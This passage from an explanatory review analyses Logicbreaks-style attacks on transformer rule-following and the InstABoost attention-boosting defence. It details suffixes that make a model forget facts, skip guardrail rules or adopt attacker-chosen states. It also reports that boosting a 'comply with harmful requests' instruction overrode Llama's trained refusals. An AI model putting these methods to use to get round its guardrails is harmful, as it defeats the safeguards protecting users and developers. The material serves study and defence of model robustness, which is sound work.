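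They also prove a limit on what any method can learn from examples. Suppose two procedures give different answers on a fraction p of the inputs. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, every learning method has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two when it is the correct one. For example, "x is larger than y" and "x is at least as large as y" differ only when the numbers are equal, so for random 32-bit numbers, about two billion examples may not be enough to tell them apart.

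Full forward chaining and forward chaining that ignores all rules with three or more conditions always give the same answers on Xue and colleagues' training problems. Here p is zero, so no number of these examples can distinguish the two procedures. Which one the network learns depends on its architecture and training method.

Starting from correct weights may not help either. György and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Guy Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the paradox paper. He initialised a transformer with weights that solved a logic task exactly, and found that further training on examples of that task could destroy the exact solution. A likely reason is that the usual training objective keeps rewarding greater confidence on the examples, even when all the answers are already right.

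### New symbols and new combinations

A rule such as "if P and Q, then R" should work whatever the letters stand for. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten-layer transformers that write out their forward-chaining steps can apply rules to new symbols. The networks were trained on problems whose statements came from a vocabulary of 150 to 9,600 symbols, with another 100 held back. All the networks did well with familiar symbols, but those with the standard architecture failed even when only the statement they were asked about was new. They either ignored the new symbol or wrote a familiar one in its place.

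The cause lies partly in how a transformer stores symbols. These networks use the same vector for a symbol when reading it in the input and when choosing the next output. Symbols that never occur in training are never the right output, so training pushes their vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step, gradually removes the remaining differences, until the network can hardly tell one new symbol from another. Lazić and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the vectors of unseen symbols move closer together with every step.

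Freezing the vectors at their random starting values let the networks handle new symbols, and adding an attention head that copies symbols from the input improved the results further. Neither change teaches the networks any logic, so the failure came mainly from how they represented symbols. A network can therefore fail a test of generalisation even though it has learned the inference step. Lazić and colleagues found the same clustering among the 99 unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the smallest model, the average similarity between the vectors of unused tokens was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01.

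Learned reasoners have a fixed list of n statements, each with its own place in the row, and training uses all of them. Because these models never receive a new symbol, they can't show whether a network could handle one.

Transformers can also have trouble with unfamiliar combinations of familiar symbols. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, gave transformers formulas with up to five variables and asked for values that make each formula true. The networks solved 94% of new formulas. Langedijk and colleagues then trained further networks with one combination of operators missing from the data. In some cases they replaced it with an equivalent, such as "not A, and not B" for "not (A or B)", so that the correct answers stayed the same.

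The transformers still solved formulas well when the combination missing from training was "not" in front of a particular variable, or "and" joined to an exclusive "or". They failed, even on the shortest formulas, when "not" had never appeared in front of "and", "or" or exclusive "or" in training. Given the task of making "not (a or b)" true, one of them set a to true and b to false, which makes the formula false. The standard transformer often answered as if the "not" were absent. These networks had apparently learned a separate rule for "not" with each operator instead of one general rule.

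The Horn rules that Xue and colleagues use have no "not" in their conditions, so a guardrail about users who are not administrators needs "the user is not an administrator" as a separate statement. Experiments with the learned reasoners therefore don't test whether a model has mastered negation, which is very common in real system prompts.

Langedijk and colleagues suggest using small networks to predict how large models generalise, since retraining a large model with parts of the data missing costs too much. They would first compare the internal workings of several small networks with those of the large model and choose the closest match. Performing the same task would not by itself make a small network suitable.

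### Telling a rule from a shortcut

Several informative tests of the learned reasoners would be easy to run. Researchers could give them two starting facts, a rule with four conditions that all hold, or a rule with one true and one false condition that does not involve H. They could also delete a rule from the pattern, as Clark and colleagues deleted sentences, and check that its conclusion disappears along with everything that depends on it. A network that has learned forward chaining should pass all these tests, within the limits on input length. Failing one would point to a specific shortcut, unless the network represents the new input badly, as with Lazić and colleagues' symbols.

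Tests of this kind can show that a model has not learned a rule but can't prove that it has, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. The alternative is circuit analysis, which identifies the attention heads and other components inside the network that produce an answer and how information passes between them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) applies this method to a transformer trained on a single artificial task. *A Implies B* (2024) extends it to a propositional logic problem in language models with up to 27 billion weights, and notes that earlier studies had either found only partial evidence for a circuit or dealt with small models. A circuit found this way explains how a model solves the problems studied, but the model may use a different circuit when the problems change.

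A network with one layer and one head is much easier to inspect. In the theoretical reasoner, a rule's raw attention score depends only on how many of its conditions are missing. Anyone with the weights of a learned reasoner can compute the same score for any rule and proof state. If the network has learned to check conditions, rules whose conditions all hold should get similar scores whether they have one condition or five, and each missing condition should lower the score. The number of conclusions should make little difference. Layer normalisation complicates the comparison because it rescales long and short rules differently, and the later rounding step would still need checking even if the scores were correct. But if longer rules score lower even when none of their conditions are missing, that would be evidence of a shortcut that the training problems could never reveal.

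## Three attacks derived from the small model

The theoretical reasoner uses a sum in place of "or", which works only if no conclusion contains a negative entry. A row with a negative entry subtracts from the sum, and if it subtracts enough, the feedforward step rounds a true statement down to 0. Xue and colleagues derive three attacks from this, one for each property of correct inference.

### What the attacker may add

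The attacker can append a fixed number of rows to the table and fill them with any numbers, but can't alter the existing rows. The starting state has to stay the same, because a network that reasons correctly from different facts hasn't broken any rule. Since the network reads the current state from the bottom row, every suffix ends with a copy of the facts row, and the attack needs only one other row.

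| Attack | Attacking row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | (0, −κδ) | (0, s₀) |
| Rule suppression | (α, −β) | (0, s₀) |
| State coercion | (0, κ(2s* − 1)) | (0, s₀) |

Here s₀ is the starting facts, δ the facts the network should forget, (α, β) the rule it should skip and s* the state the attacker wants. The positive number κ sets the strength of the attack. In the last attack, 2s* − 1 is +1 wherever the target state is 1 and −1 wherever it is 0.

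The rows for amnesia and coercion have no conditions, so they apply in every round. The suppression row has the same conditions as its target, so it applies exactly when the target does.

### Fact amnesia

In the crafting example with μ = 5, an attacker who wants the network to forget A, the sheep, uses a row with −κ in the place for A and zeros everywhere else. In round 1, five rows now apply: A→B, D→E, the original facts, the attacking row and the copy of the facts. Each contributes with a factor of ρ = 5/5 = 1. The place for A starts at 1, gains 1 from each of the two facts rows and loses κ, so it ends up at 3 − κ. The feedforward step turns this into 0 if it is at most 1/3, which requires κ ≥ 8/3.

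In general, suppose m rows apply, including the suffix, and k of them assert the fact. The attack then needs

κ ≥ k + (2/3)·(m/μ)

Each additional row that repeats the fact therefore raises the required strength by slightly more than 1. A larger μ, which the network needs for longer inputs, slightly lowers it. Guardieiro and colleagues later proposed a defence that also works by raising the strength an attacker needs.

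The table below shows the first two rounds of this attack with κ = 3, followed by the suppression attack described in the next subsection.

| Attack | Round | Applicable rows | A | B | C | D | E | F | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 010110 |
| Forget A | 2 | 6 | −0.83 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 0 | 011110 |
| Suppress D→E | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 110100 |
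| Suppress D→E | 2 | 7 | 3.14 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 | 111100 |

The sheep disappears in round 1 and doesn't come back, because the attacking row stays in the table and keeps outweighing the two facts rows. But the network still derives wool (B) in round 1, when the bottom row still contains the sheep, and derives string (C) from the wool one round later. Forgetting a starting fact therefore happens too late to block the rules that use it in round 1. For example, if both conditions of the guardrail about administrators and bombs are starting facts, the rejection follows in round 1, and amnesia about either fact can't prevent it. Amnesia could only block a rule that needs the fact in a later round.

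The two added rows also have a side effect in round 3. Eight rows apply, one more than μ = 5 allows, so the fishing rod comes out as neither true nor false, as it did with the brick recipe. With μ = 6, the network would derive the rod normally and still forget the sheep. Xue and colleagues' theorem covers only the first step after the attack, where this problem doesn't arise.

An attacker can also aim the same kind of row at a statement that the network has not yet derived. Setting κ ≥ 2/3 is enough to keep wool out of the state in round 1. This threshold is a quarter of the one for removing the sheep, because wool starts at 0 and has only one supporting row. The attack breaks maximality instead of monotonicity, since wool was never in the state, and it blocks every rule that would produce wool.

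### Rule suppression

The attacker suppresses D→E, the rule that turns a log into a stick, by adding the row (D, −E). In round 1 both rows apply and get the same attention, so their contributions to E cancel exactly for any μ. The network outputs {A, B, D}, which violates maximality. In round 2 it derives string, and after that nothing changes. The player can make neither a stick nor a fishing rod, because C∧E→F requires E, which is never derived.

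This attack is more selective than amnesia. The attacking row subtracts only from E, and the other rules lose only the small share of attention that any additional rows take.

The cancellation fails if a second applicable rule also yields E. Suppose the rulebook also contains A→E. Six rows then apply in round 1. Two add to E and one subtracts from it, which leaves 5/6 · (2 − 1), or about 0.83. The feedforward step rounds this up to 1, so the network derives the stick. The sequence therefore doesn't violate maximality, which requires only that the rule's conclusion be in the next state, regardless of which rule put it there. To remove the stick, the attacker would have to cancel both rules, for example with the row (D, −2E).

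The theorem in the main text of *Logicbreaks* assumes that all rules are unique, but the problem can still occur because D→E and A→E are different rules.

The appendix version of the theorem has another error. It requires a rule (α, β) in Γ such that

α ⊆ s₀ and β \ Apply[Γ](s₀) ≠ ∅

where the backslash means "without". The second condition thus asks for a conclusion that is missing from the next correct state. No rule can satisfy both conditions. If α is contained in s₀, the rule applies, and Apply[Γ](s₀) contains its whole conclusion by definition. Read literally, the theorem covers no cases.

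The intended condition was almost certainly β \ s₀ ≠ ∅, meaning that the rule would add something new. The July 2024 version of Xue and colleagues' paper states in words that β must contain propositions not yet known. With the row (α, −β), the theorem also needs the assumption that at least one of these new propositions follows from no other applicable rule. Alternatively, the row could be (α, −κβ), with κ large enough to outweigh any number of rules. Xue and colleagues may have meant this, because the theorem requires a "sufficiently large κ" although its suffix doesn't contain κ. Either correction makes the theorem true.

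### State coercion

State coercion raises or lowers every place at once. To make the network conclude {F}, a fishing rod and nothing else, the attacker uses a row with +κ for F and −κ for the other five statements. With μ = 5 in round 1, the places for A and D come to 3 − κ, those for B and E to 1 − κ, C to −κ and F to κ. The output is exactly {F} when κ ≥ 8/3.

This violates soundness only if the target contains at least one statement outside Apply[Γ](s₀). Xue and colleagues state that it does so for any target other than the correct next state, which is too broad. If the target is {A}, the network drops the log and fails to apply two rules, but the step is still sound because its output contains no unsupported statement.

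The paper's illustration of the attack continues from {F} to {B, C, E}. The suffix above can't produce this sequence in the hand-set network, because it stays in the table and pushes towards {F} again in every later round. To steer each round separately, an attacker would need more rows, such as one with F as a condition, which would take effect only after the fishing rod has appeared.

### From hand-set to trained networks

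Xue and colleagues then tried the three suffixes against their learned reasoners on the problems with the six-rule pattern described earlier. The amnesia attack targeted A, the only starting fact, and the suppression attack targeted the rule C∧D→F. The coercion attack targeted random states in which each statement was true with probability 3/n. An amnesia or suppression attack counted as successful only if all three predicted states matched the expected ones exactly.

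The suffixes failed at first because the learned reasoners use layer normalisation, which largely undoes the effect of a large κ. If a row goes straight into normalisation, an entry of −100 for A among zeros has about the same effect as an entry of −1.

Xue and colleagues solved this by repeating the attacking row several times before the final facts row. Normalisation acts on each row separately, so it can't reduce the number of rows. In the hand-set network, several copies of a weak row can also be used instead of a stronger one. Three copies of a row with −1 for A remove the sheep in round 1 of the crafting example, bringing the sheep's value to 1 + 5/7 · (2 − 3), or about 0.29.

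With repetition, amnesia and suppression succeeded at high rates in tests on 16,384 samples, but the success rate sometimes fell as the number of copies grew. Xue and colleagues attribute this to their strict criterion for success. When they counted any departure from the correct output as a success, the rate mostly rose with the number of copies. The hand-set network is an example of how this might happen. With four copies instead of three, eight rows apply in round 1, and the value for wool drops to 0.625. The attack still removes the sheep, but it now also damages a conclusion it was supposed to leave alone.

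High success rates for suppression attacks count against one of the possible shortcuts, treating "and" as "or" in the fixed pattern. Suppressing C∧D→F leaves the network with E but not F, so only one condition of E∧F→G holds. A network that treated this "and" as "or" would still derive G, and the attack would fail under the strict criterion, assuming that the expected states are those of forward chaining without the suppressed rule. Similarly, a successful amnesia attack forces the network to continue from states without A, which never appeared in training.

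State coercion failed even when the suffix was repeated. Xue and colleagues tested 1,024 suffixes on 512 inputs each, and found that more copies of a suffix made the outputs for different inputs more similar but did not produce the target state. DebugML describes this as converging behaviour. The outputs may converge because the added copies take up more of the attention, so the rest of the input matters less.

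The failure itself may also be due to normalisation. An amnesia row for a single fact has one nonzero entry, while a coercion row has n of them, and normalisation gives both rows the same overall spread. If n = 64 and the rows go straight into normalisation, the amnesia row's single entry becomes about −11.3. In a coercion row with three target statements, the entries become about +2.7 for the targets and −1.0 for the other statements. The zeros in the first half, which mean "no conditions", become about +0.8, so the network may no longer process the row as unconditional. Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

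### Suffixes found by optimisation

A suffix derived from one set of weights may be a poor attack on another, so Xue and colleagues also searched for suffixes directly. They chose sequences of states that violate one of the three properties, then adjusted the numbers in two added rows to bring the learned reasoner's predictions as close as possible to those sequences. The table shows the results for networks of width 2n, along with the average attention on the suppressed rule.

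| n | Amnesia success | Suppression success | Coercion success | Attention without suffix | Attention with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The trained networks are thus vulnerable to state coercion too. The suffix derived from the theory fails to achieve it because of the suffix's form.

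High success rates are weak evidence for the theory, because an attacker who can set every number in two rows has a great deal of freedom. A better test is whether the optimised suffixes resemble the derived ones. For amnesia, the entries for the targeted facts had an average magnitude of 0.63 to 0.91, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the other entries. This fits the prediction that the attack concentrates on the facts it is meant to erase, although magnitude doesn't show whether the entries were negative. The July 2024 version gave 0.01 to 0.04 for the targeted entries, less than for the others, which contradicted the caption.

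For coercion, Xue and colleagues point out that the suffix entries are much larger than those of the original input, averaging 3.89 compared with 0.05 for n = 64. But the input consists mostly of zeros, and its average is close to 3/n because of how they generated the rules. A suffix made up only of +1 and −1 would already have an average magnitude of 1, so 1 is a fairer baseline. The optimised suffixes still exceed it, with averages from 1.45 to 3.89.

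The results for suppression differ most from the derived attack. The row (α, −β) is supposed to cancel a rule without reducing its attention, apart from some dilution. In the trained networks, attention on the suppressed rule fell by 36% to 48%. The targeted rule first applies in round 2, when there are already seven applicable rows. If attention were split evenly, adding two more would reduce the rule's attention by only about 22%. Xue and colleagues conclude that the optimised suffixes suppress rules by drawing attention away from them.

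### Drawing attention away from a rule

They support this with a theorem on attention suppression. It divides the 2n × 2n table of numbers behind the raw scores, the product of the query and key matrices, into four n × n blocks:

| | conditions | conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| **conditions** | M_aa | M_ab |
| **conclusions** | M_ba | M_bb |

If M_ab is non-singular (invertible), then for any rule (α, β) there is an adversarial row (α_atk, −β) that scores higher than the rule. The proof fixes the conclusion at −β and chooses conditions α_atk, which may contain any numbers, to raise the score. Because attention weights sum to 1, a row with a much higher score leaves little weight for the rule.

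The theorem as printed concerns the wrong direction, however. Its formula,

αᵀM_ab s + βᵀM_bb s

is the score that determines how much the rule's row draws on the state's row. The next state depends on the reverse, how much the bottom row draws on the rule, which is

sᵀM_ba α + sᵀM_bb β + a term from the query bias

The proof therefore needs M_ba where it uses M_ab, and it has to take the query bias into account.

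This correction changes what the theorem implies for the hand-set network. Xue and colleagues set M_ab to zero there, and explain that their derived attack doesn't exploit attention suppression because it targets a sparse construction. But M_ba in that network is λ times the identity matrix, which is invertible, so the attack is possible. An applicable rule scores 0, the highest score possible for a row of zeros and ones. A row with negative conditions can score higher, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. If every condition is −1, the score is λ times the number of missing statements. In round 1 of the crafting example, four statements are missing, so with λ = 10 the row scores 40 and takes practically all the attention.

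In the printed proof, the choice of α_atk depends on the state s, so a row that works in round 1 might not work in round 2. Without a query bias, the attacker could avoid this dependence by adding c·M_ba⁻¹1 to the rule's conditions, where 1 again stands for a list of ones. This raises the score by c for each true statement, so a large enough c works for every nonempty state. With a bias, a single row isn't guaranteed to work for all states. In the hand-set network, though, the row of −1s outscores every rule until all statements are true, when its score falls to 0.

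The attack also hits the other rules. Let a be the share of attention that the added rows take. If the scores of the original rows don't change, softmax gives

new weight of row j = (1 − a) · old weight of row j

for every original row. Drawing attention away therefore weakens all the rules in the same proportion. In the crafting example, the row of −1s stops the network from deriving not only the stick but also the wool, and the state stays at {A, D}.

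The July 2024 version of *Logicbreaks* used nearly this attack for rule suppression. Its row had 1 for the target rule's conditions, −κ for all other conditions, and no conclusions. In the hand-set network, this row suppresses every rule that would add something new, so it is much less precise than the later row (α, −β).

DebugML describes rule suppression as drawing attention away from the target rule, and adds as a technicality that the suffix must leave the other rules unaffected. In a network with one attention head, added rows can't suppress only the target rule through attention alone if the scores of the original rows stay the same. Yet the optimised suffixes seem to be selective. If they had the same target as the derived suffixes, they had to stop C∧D→F without stopping B∧C→E, which first applies in the same round.

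Something besides a general loss of attention must therefore distinguish the two rules. The added rows may subtract from F, as in the derived attack. They may change the bottom row, and with it the query that determines all the scores. Or the network may need more attention to derive F than to derive E, so that the same proportional loss affects only F. The fall from 0.29 to 0.16 is compatible with all three. Measuring attention on the other rules would show whether the loss is selective. Setting the value vectors of the added rows to zero, while keeping their attention weights, would show whether subtraction matters. So far, the evidence supports a loss of attention as part of the mechanism but doesn't rule out subtraction.

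Layer normalisation also limits what a single row can do, because the theorem relies on scaling up α_atk until the score is high enough, and normalisation largely prevents this. Xue and colleagues call the non-singularity assumption mild because the relevant matrices in trained networks are usually only approximately low-rank. Such a matrix has an inverse, but reaching the required score may take very large entries in the row, which normalisation would shrink.

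### Whether real tokens can act as negative rows

One can object that the derived attacks use negative numbers, which correspond to no statement. The vectors of real tokens also have some negative entries, but that doesn't mean any token subtracts a particular fact or rule.

Xue and colleagues call the negative entries a simplifying assumption. They reply that their attacks operate in the embedding space, the vector space in which tokens are represented, and that some tokens may have vectors that play the role of negative values. In the July 2024 version they add that language models may not use all of this space when they reason. They also cite an experiment in which they read proof states as zeros and ones from GPT-2's internal vectors, but this supports only the binary description of ordinary reasoning and doesn't show whether any token has the effect of a −1.

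The objection doesn't affect all three attacks equally. An attacker limited to zeros and ones can still break soundness by adding the row (0, F), which encodes the claim that the player has a fishing rod. In round 1 of the crafting example, with a copy of the facts below it, this row brings F to exactly 1. The network's reasoning is in a sense correct, but its table includes the attacker's claim, and nothing in the table marks which rows come from the developer. The attacker can't use this method to remove the network's other conclusions, which full state coercion requires.

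The amnesia and suppression attacks depend much more on negative numbers. In Horn logic, adding rules and facts never removes a conclusion. The hand-set network follows this logic exactly within its length limit, so no suffix of zeros and ones can make it forget a fact or skip a rule. Beyond that limit, an attacker can suppress new conclusions by adding many harmless rules that apply, as in the brick recipe, but this dilution isn't selective.

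Unlike Horn logic, ordinary language has words for withdrawing a statement, such as "ignore" and "except". A language model must represent these words somehow, possibly with vectors that subtract. The small reasoners can't be used to test this because they contain no words, so Xue and colleagues turned to GPT-2 and Llama, where an attacker has to use real tokens.

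## A proven defence: extra attention to the instructions

Guardieiro and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Logicbreaks*, used the same small network to develop a defence against Xue and colleagues' three attacks. The defence boosts attention to the instruction by adding a constant B to its raw attention scores before softmax turns them into weights. It requires no retraining, and in the hand-set network one can prove how much stronger an attack must become to overcome it.

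### What the boost does to the weights

The defence divides the applicable rows into instruction rules, which come from the developer, and competing rules, which are all the others. The competing rules include rows that an attacker wrote, rows that a user supplied for good reasons, rows that the network appended to record an earlier step, and the starting facts.

Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply. Without the boost they all score 0 and get equal weights. With it, the instruction rules score B, so softmax counts each of them as e^B and each competing rule as e⁰ = 1. The total is

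D(B) = m·e^B + k

An instruction rule therefore gets a weight of e^B/D(B) and a competing rule 1/D(B), apart from the tiny amount that leaks to rows that don't apply. The next state before rounding is therefore

s + (μ·e^B/D(B))·Σβ (instruction rules) + (μ/D(B))·Σβ (competing rules)

At B = 2, each instruction rule has about 7.4 times the influence of a competing rule.

The proofs require B to be smaller than λ, the penalty for each missing condition, because the boost also raises the scores of instruction rules that don't apply. At B = λ, an instruction rule with one missing condition would score as high as an applicable competing row. This matters most when no instruction rule applies, because the gap that keeps out inapplicable rules then shrinks from λ to λ − B.

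### How strong an attack has to be

The lower bounds follow from the rounding thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3. In fact amnesia, the statement starts at 1, and the attacking row subtracts κ·μ/D(B). To bring the value down to 1/3, it has to subtract at least 2/3, so

κ ≥ (2/3)·D(B)/μ

State coercion has the same bound, since the row has to lift a statement from 0 to 2/3. In rule suppression, the instruction rule adds μ·e^B/D(B) and the attacking row subtracts κ·μ/D(B). What remains must be at most 1/3, so

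κ ≥ e^B − (1/3)·D(B)/μ

Leakage lowers these bounds slightly.

Guardieiro and colleagues summarise the benefit as an inflation factor, D(B)/D(0), which lies between 1 and e^B. In their main text, they apply this factor to all three attacks, up to constants. But in the bound for suppression, D(B) has a minus sign, and the growth comes from the separate term e^B.

In round 1 of the crafting example, the recipes A→B and D→E apply, so m = 2. The starting facts, the attacking row and the copy of the facts make k = 3. With μ = 5, D rises from 5 to 17.78 when B goes from 0 to 2, an inflation factor of 3.56. The following table gives the exact strength each attack needs, ignoring leakage.

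| Attack in round 1 | κ needed at B = 0 | κ needed at B = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress D→E | 0.67 | 6.20 | 9.3 times |
| Forget A | 2.67 | 4.37 | 1.6 times |
| Add F, whatever else is true | 0.67 | 2.37 | 3.6 times |
| Force exactly {F} | 2.67 | 6.20 | 2.3 times |

The boost defeats both attacks worked through earlier. The row (D, −E) now leaves 1.80 in the place for the stick, and the amnesia row with κ = 3 leaves 0.72 in the place for the sheep, both of which round to 1.

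Only one of the four increases matches the inflation factor. Suppression becomes harder by more than e² ≈ 7.4, the inflation factor's upper limit, because the boost both strengthens the recipe and weakens the attacking row.

Amnesia gains much less. The two rows that repeat the fact "sheep" are competing rules as well, so the boost weakens them along with the attack. If p competing rows assert the fact and no instruction rule does, the true threshold is

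κ ≥ p + (2/3)·D(B)/μ

The lower bound leaves out p. It rises by the full inflation factor of 3.56, from 0.67 to 2.37, while the true threshold rises only from 2.67 to 4.37. Guardieiro and colleagues' statement that the required κ grows by at least the inflation factor therefore holds only for the lower bound. The boost adds (2/3)·m·(e^B − 1)/μ to the threshold, here 1.70, however many rows repeat the fact.

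The proof for coercion also needs a stronger assumption. It assumes that the other context rows contribute nothing negative to the target statement, but they must contribute nothing at all. For example, if the user had supplied a harmless recipe for a fishing rod, the rod could appear without any attack.

### What harmless context loses

Users also supply rules that the model should follow. Suppose there is no attack, the developer's four recipes are the instruction, and a player mentions another recipe, A→G, which turns a sheep into mutton. In round 1, two instruction rules apply and there are two competing rows, the starting facts and A→G, so mutton gets μ/D(B).

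| Boost B | D(B) | Value for G | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.44 | 0.672 | 1 |
| 2 | 16.78 | 0.298 | 0 |

At B = 1 the network still barely derives mutton. When B is between about 1.01 and 1.87, the output is neither true nor false, and above that the network does not apply the player's recipe. In later rounds, a smaller boost is enough to disrupt the recipe because more rows apply. If the player's recipe started from wool instead of a sheep, it would first apply in round 2, where it would contribute 0.83 without the boost but only 0.45 at B = 1.

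Guardieiro and colleagues prove that the network follows both sets of rules correctly as long as μ/D(B) is at least 2/3 in every round, with a small allowance for leakage. Since one can choose μ in the hand-set network, a larger μ would save the player's recipe at B = 2. But μ also amplifies the attacking row. The condition for harmless context is the same as D(B)/μ ≤ 3/2, and substituting this into the bounds for attacks gives

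- at most 1 for coercion,
- at most p + 1 for the true amnesia threshold, and
- at least e^B − 1/2 for suppression.

For example, μ = 12 is large enough for context rules to work at B = 2 even with the attacking rows present. Suppressing D→E then takes a κ of 6.90, but adding an unsupported fishing rod takes a κ of only 0.99. An attacker can add the fishing rod with the ordinary row (0, F) described earlier.

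This limitation arises because the boost treats all competing rows alike, not because the proofs are flawed. If a harmless row can add a statement, a hostile one can too. A boost that still lets the context have an effect can protect the developer's rules very well against suppression, but it can't prevent the context from adding false facts.

### Limits of the guarantee

The bounds also cover only one step at a time, and only if at least one instruction rule applies in that step. If none applies (m = 0), D(B) equals k and the boost doesn't change the thresholds. An attacker could therefore target a guardrail's conditions instead of the guardrail itself. If the guardrail depends on a statement that a context rule derives, blocking that statement keeps the guardrail from ever applying, and the boost doesn't make this harder until another instruction rule applies.

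The guarantee covers only attacking rows that score the same as an ordinary applicable row, so it excludes attention suppression. At λ = 10, the row of −1s described earlier scores 40 in round 1, and the boost has to stay below 10, so it can't make up the difference. This gap matters because the suffixes that Xue and colleagues found by optimisation drew attention away from the target rule. Trained networks with layer normalisation limit how high a row can score, so a boost may still help there, but the theorems don't establish by how much.

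Someone also has to tell the software which tokens to boost. That is easy for a system prompt but impossible for a trained refusal.

Length is a further problem. The inflation factor can be written as

1 + (e^B − 1)·m/(m + k)

and it approaches 1 as k grows. With m = 2 and B = 2 it is 3.56 for three competing rows, 1.13 for a hundred and 1.01 for a thousand. The records that the network appends add to k as well. Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge this loss, which would be serious for a chatbot with a short system prompt and a long conversation.

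For the instruction rules themselves, though, the boost helps with long inputs up to a point. Without it, the two recipes in round 1 work reliably with at most 5 competing rows; at B = 2, they work with up to 40. Beyond about 96 rows, a new conclusion supported by one boosted rule comes out as 0 even without an attack. To keep the instruction's share of attention constant, B would have to rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in k, and each increase in B would further reduce the weight on each context row.

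### The test on a learned reasoner

To test whether the prediction holds for trained models, Guardieiro and colleagues applied the boost to a learned reasoner of the kind Xue and colleagues trained, using the same problems and repeated suffixes. The larger B was, the more repetitions it took to cause fact amnesia or rule suppression. The coercion suffix had never worked reliably on trained networks, so they measured how quickly the outputs for different inputs became alike as the suffix got longer, and found that the boost slowed this down.

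Without a suffix, accuracy fell only from 99.6% at B = 0 to 99.3% at B = 2.5. They describe this as consistent with their theorem on harmless context, but the result hardly tests the theorem. The clean problems contain only a rulebook and a starting fact, with no further rules from a user, so every new conclusion comes from a boosted rule and the theory predicts no loss at all. Testing whether the boost reduces accuracy would require moving a few of the needed rules out of the boosted part.

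The results show that the defence works in the predicted direction on learned weights. Layer normalisation prevents a direct comparison of κ, so it remains unclear whether the required number of repetitions grows as fast as the bounds suggest.

### From one head to a full language model

InstABoost applies this boost to language models. It treats the instruction's tokens as the instruction rules and adds B to their attention scores in every head of every layer. This is equivalent to multiplying their unnormalised attention weights by M = e^B. Guardieiro and colleagues tried values of M from 1 to 20, so B was at most about 3.

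Earlier methods had already increased the attention on instructions. *Pay Attention to What Matters*, by Silva, Ayed and colleagues, used one called GUIDE to raise the attention scores of instruction tokens. Two others, PASTA and SpotLight, served as comparisons. PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), changes only selected heads, multiplying their attention on all other text by a small number. The usual value of 0.01 is equivalent to boosting the instruction's scores by ln 100, or about 4.6. SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor's *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), covers all heads and adjusts the boost during generation, raising the instruction's share of attention when it drops below a target.

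Adjusting the boost could counteract the loss of protection in long inputs, but it also makes it harder to control how much attention the rest of the text loses. If the instruction starts with little attention, SpotLight applies a large boost, whether or not the model needs the rest of the text at that moment. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that when the target is set above a certain level, a harmless rule from the user can no longer establish a new fact.

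They tested the methods on Llama 3 8B with 15 tasks, each with a brief instruction. Six asked the model to express an emotion while answering, and four asked it to answer like someone seeking power or wealth. Two concerned harmful requests, two concerned factual questions, and one asked the model to complete a toxic sentence respectfully. For comparison, they also tested latent steering, a family of methods that change the model's internal vectors directly. One such method adds the average difference between vectors for wanted and unwanted behaviour.

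| Method | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Factual questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| Latent steering (linear) | 0.580 | 0.270 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.480 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.000 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.025 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

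The numbers are success rates. InstABoost performs best overall, but not on every task. On factual questions, it has the same success rate as the plain instruction.

The comparison with PASTA is also uneven. InstABoost's strength was tuned for each task on separate examples, while PASTA's stayed at 0.01. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that this setting worsened results on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. The same paper notes that choosing PASTA's heads with 1,000 examples takes over a million runs of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

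The outputs support part of the theory about context. With a high target, SpotLight's answers were often fluent but no longer addressed the question. Asked to define art in a sad manner, the model only described its sadness. InstABoost still answered the question at M = 19, or B = 2.9, far above the level at which the hand-set network loses the player's recipe. So the trade-off appears in Llama, but the numbers from the small network don't apply there. There is no reason to expect them to, since a trained model has many heads and no fixed threshold of 2/3.

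### The boost protects whatever text it is applied to

In the two jailbreak tasks, the instruction asked the model to comply with harmful requests. Boosting attention to that instruction raised the model's compliance rate from 0.000 to 0.594. The defence therefore worked as an attack here, because it helped the instruction override the model's trained refusals.

In the theory, "instruction" means only the rows that receive the boost. Whoever controls the software that runs the model chooses those rows, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. A company can boost its system prompt, and someone who has downloaded the weights of an open model can boost a request to ignore safety training.

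The 0.594 figure may overstate how much harmful help the model gave. Guardieiro and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier to decide whether an output was harmful. In both examples they print, the boosted model writes a single first-person sentence, as if it were someone with the harmful intention, but doesn't carry out the request. Latent steering with a random vector scored 0.825 on these tasks, higher than any method designed for the purpose, so either the model's refusals were easy to disrupt or the classifier labelled outputs as harmful too readily.

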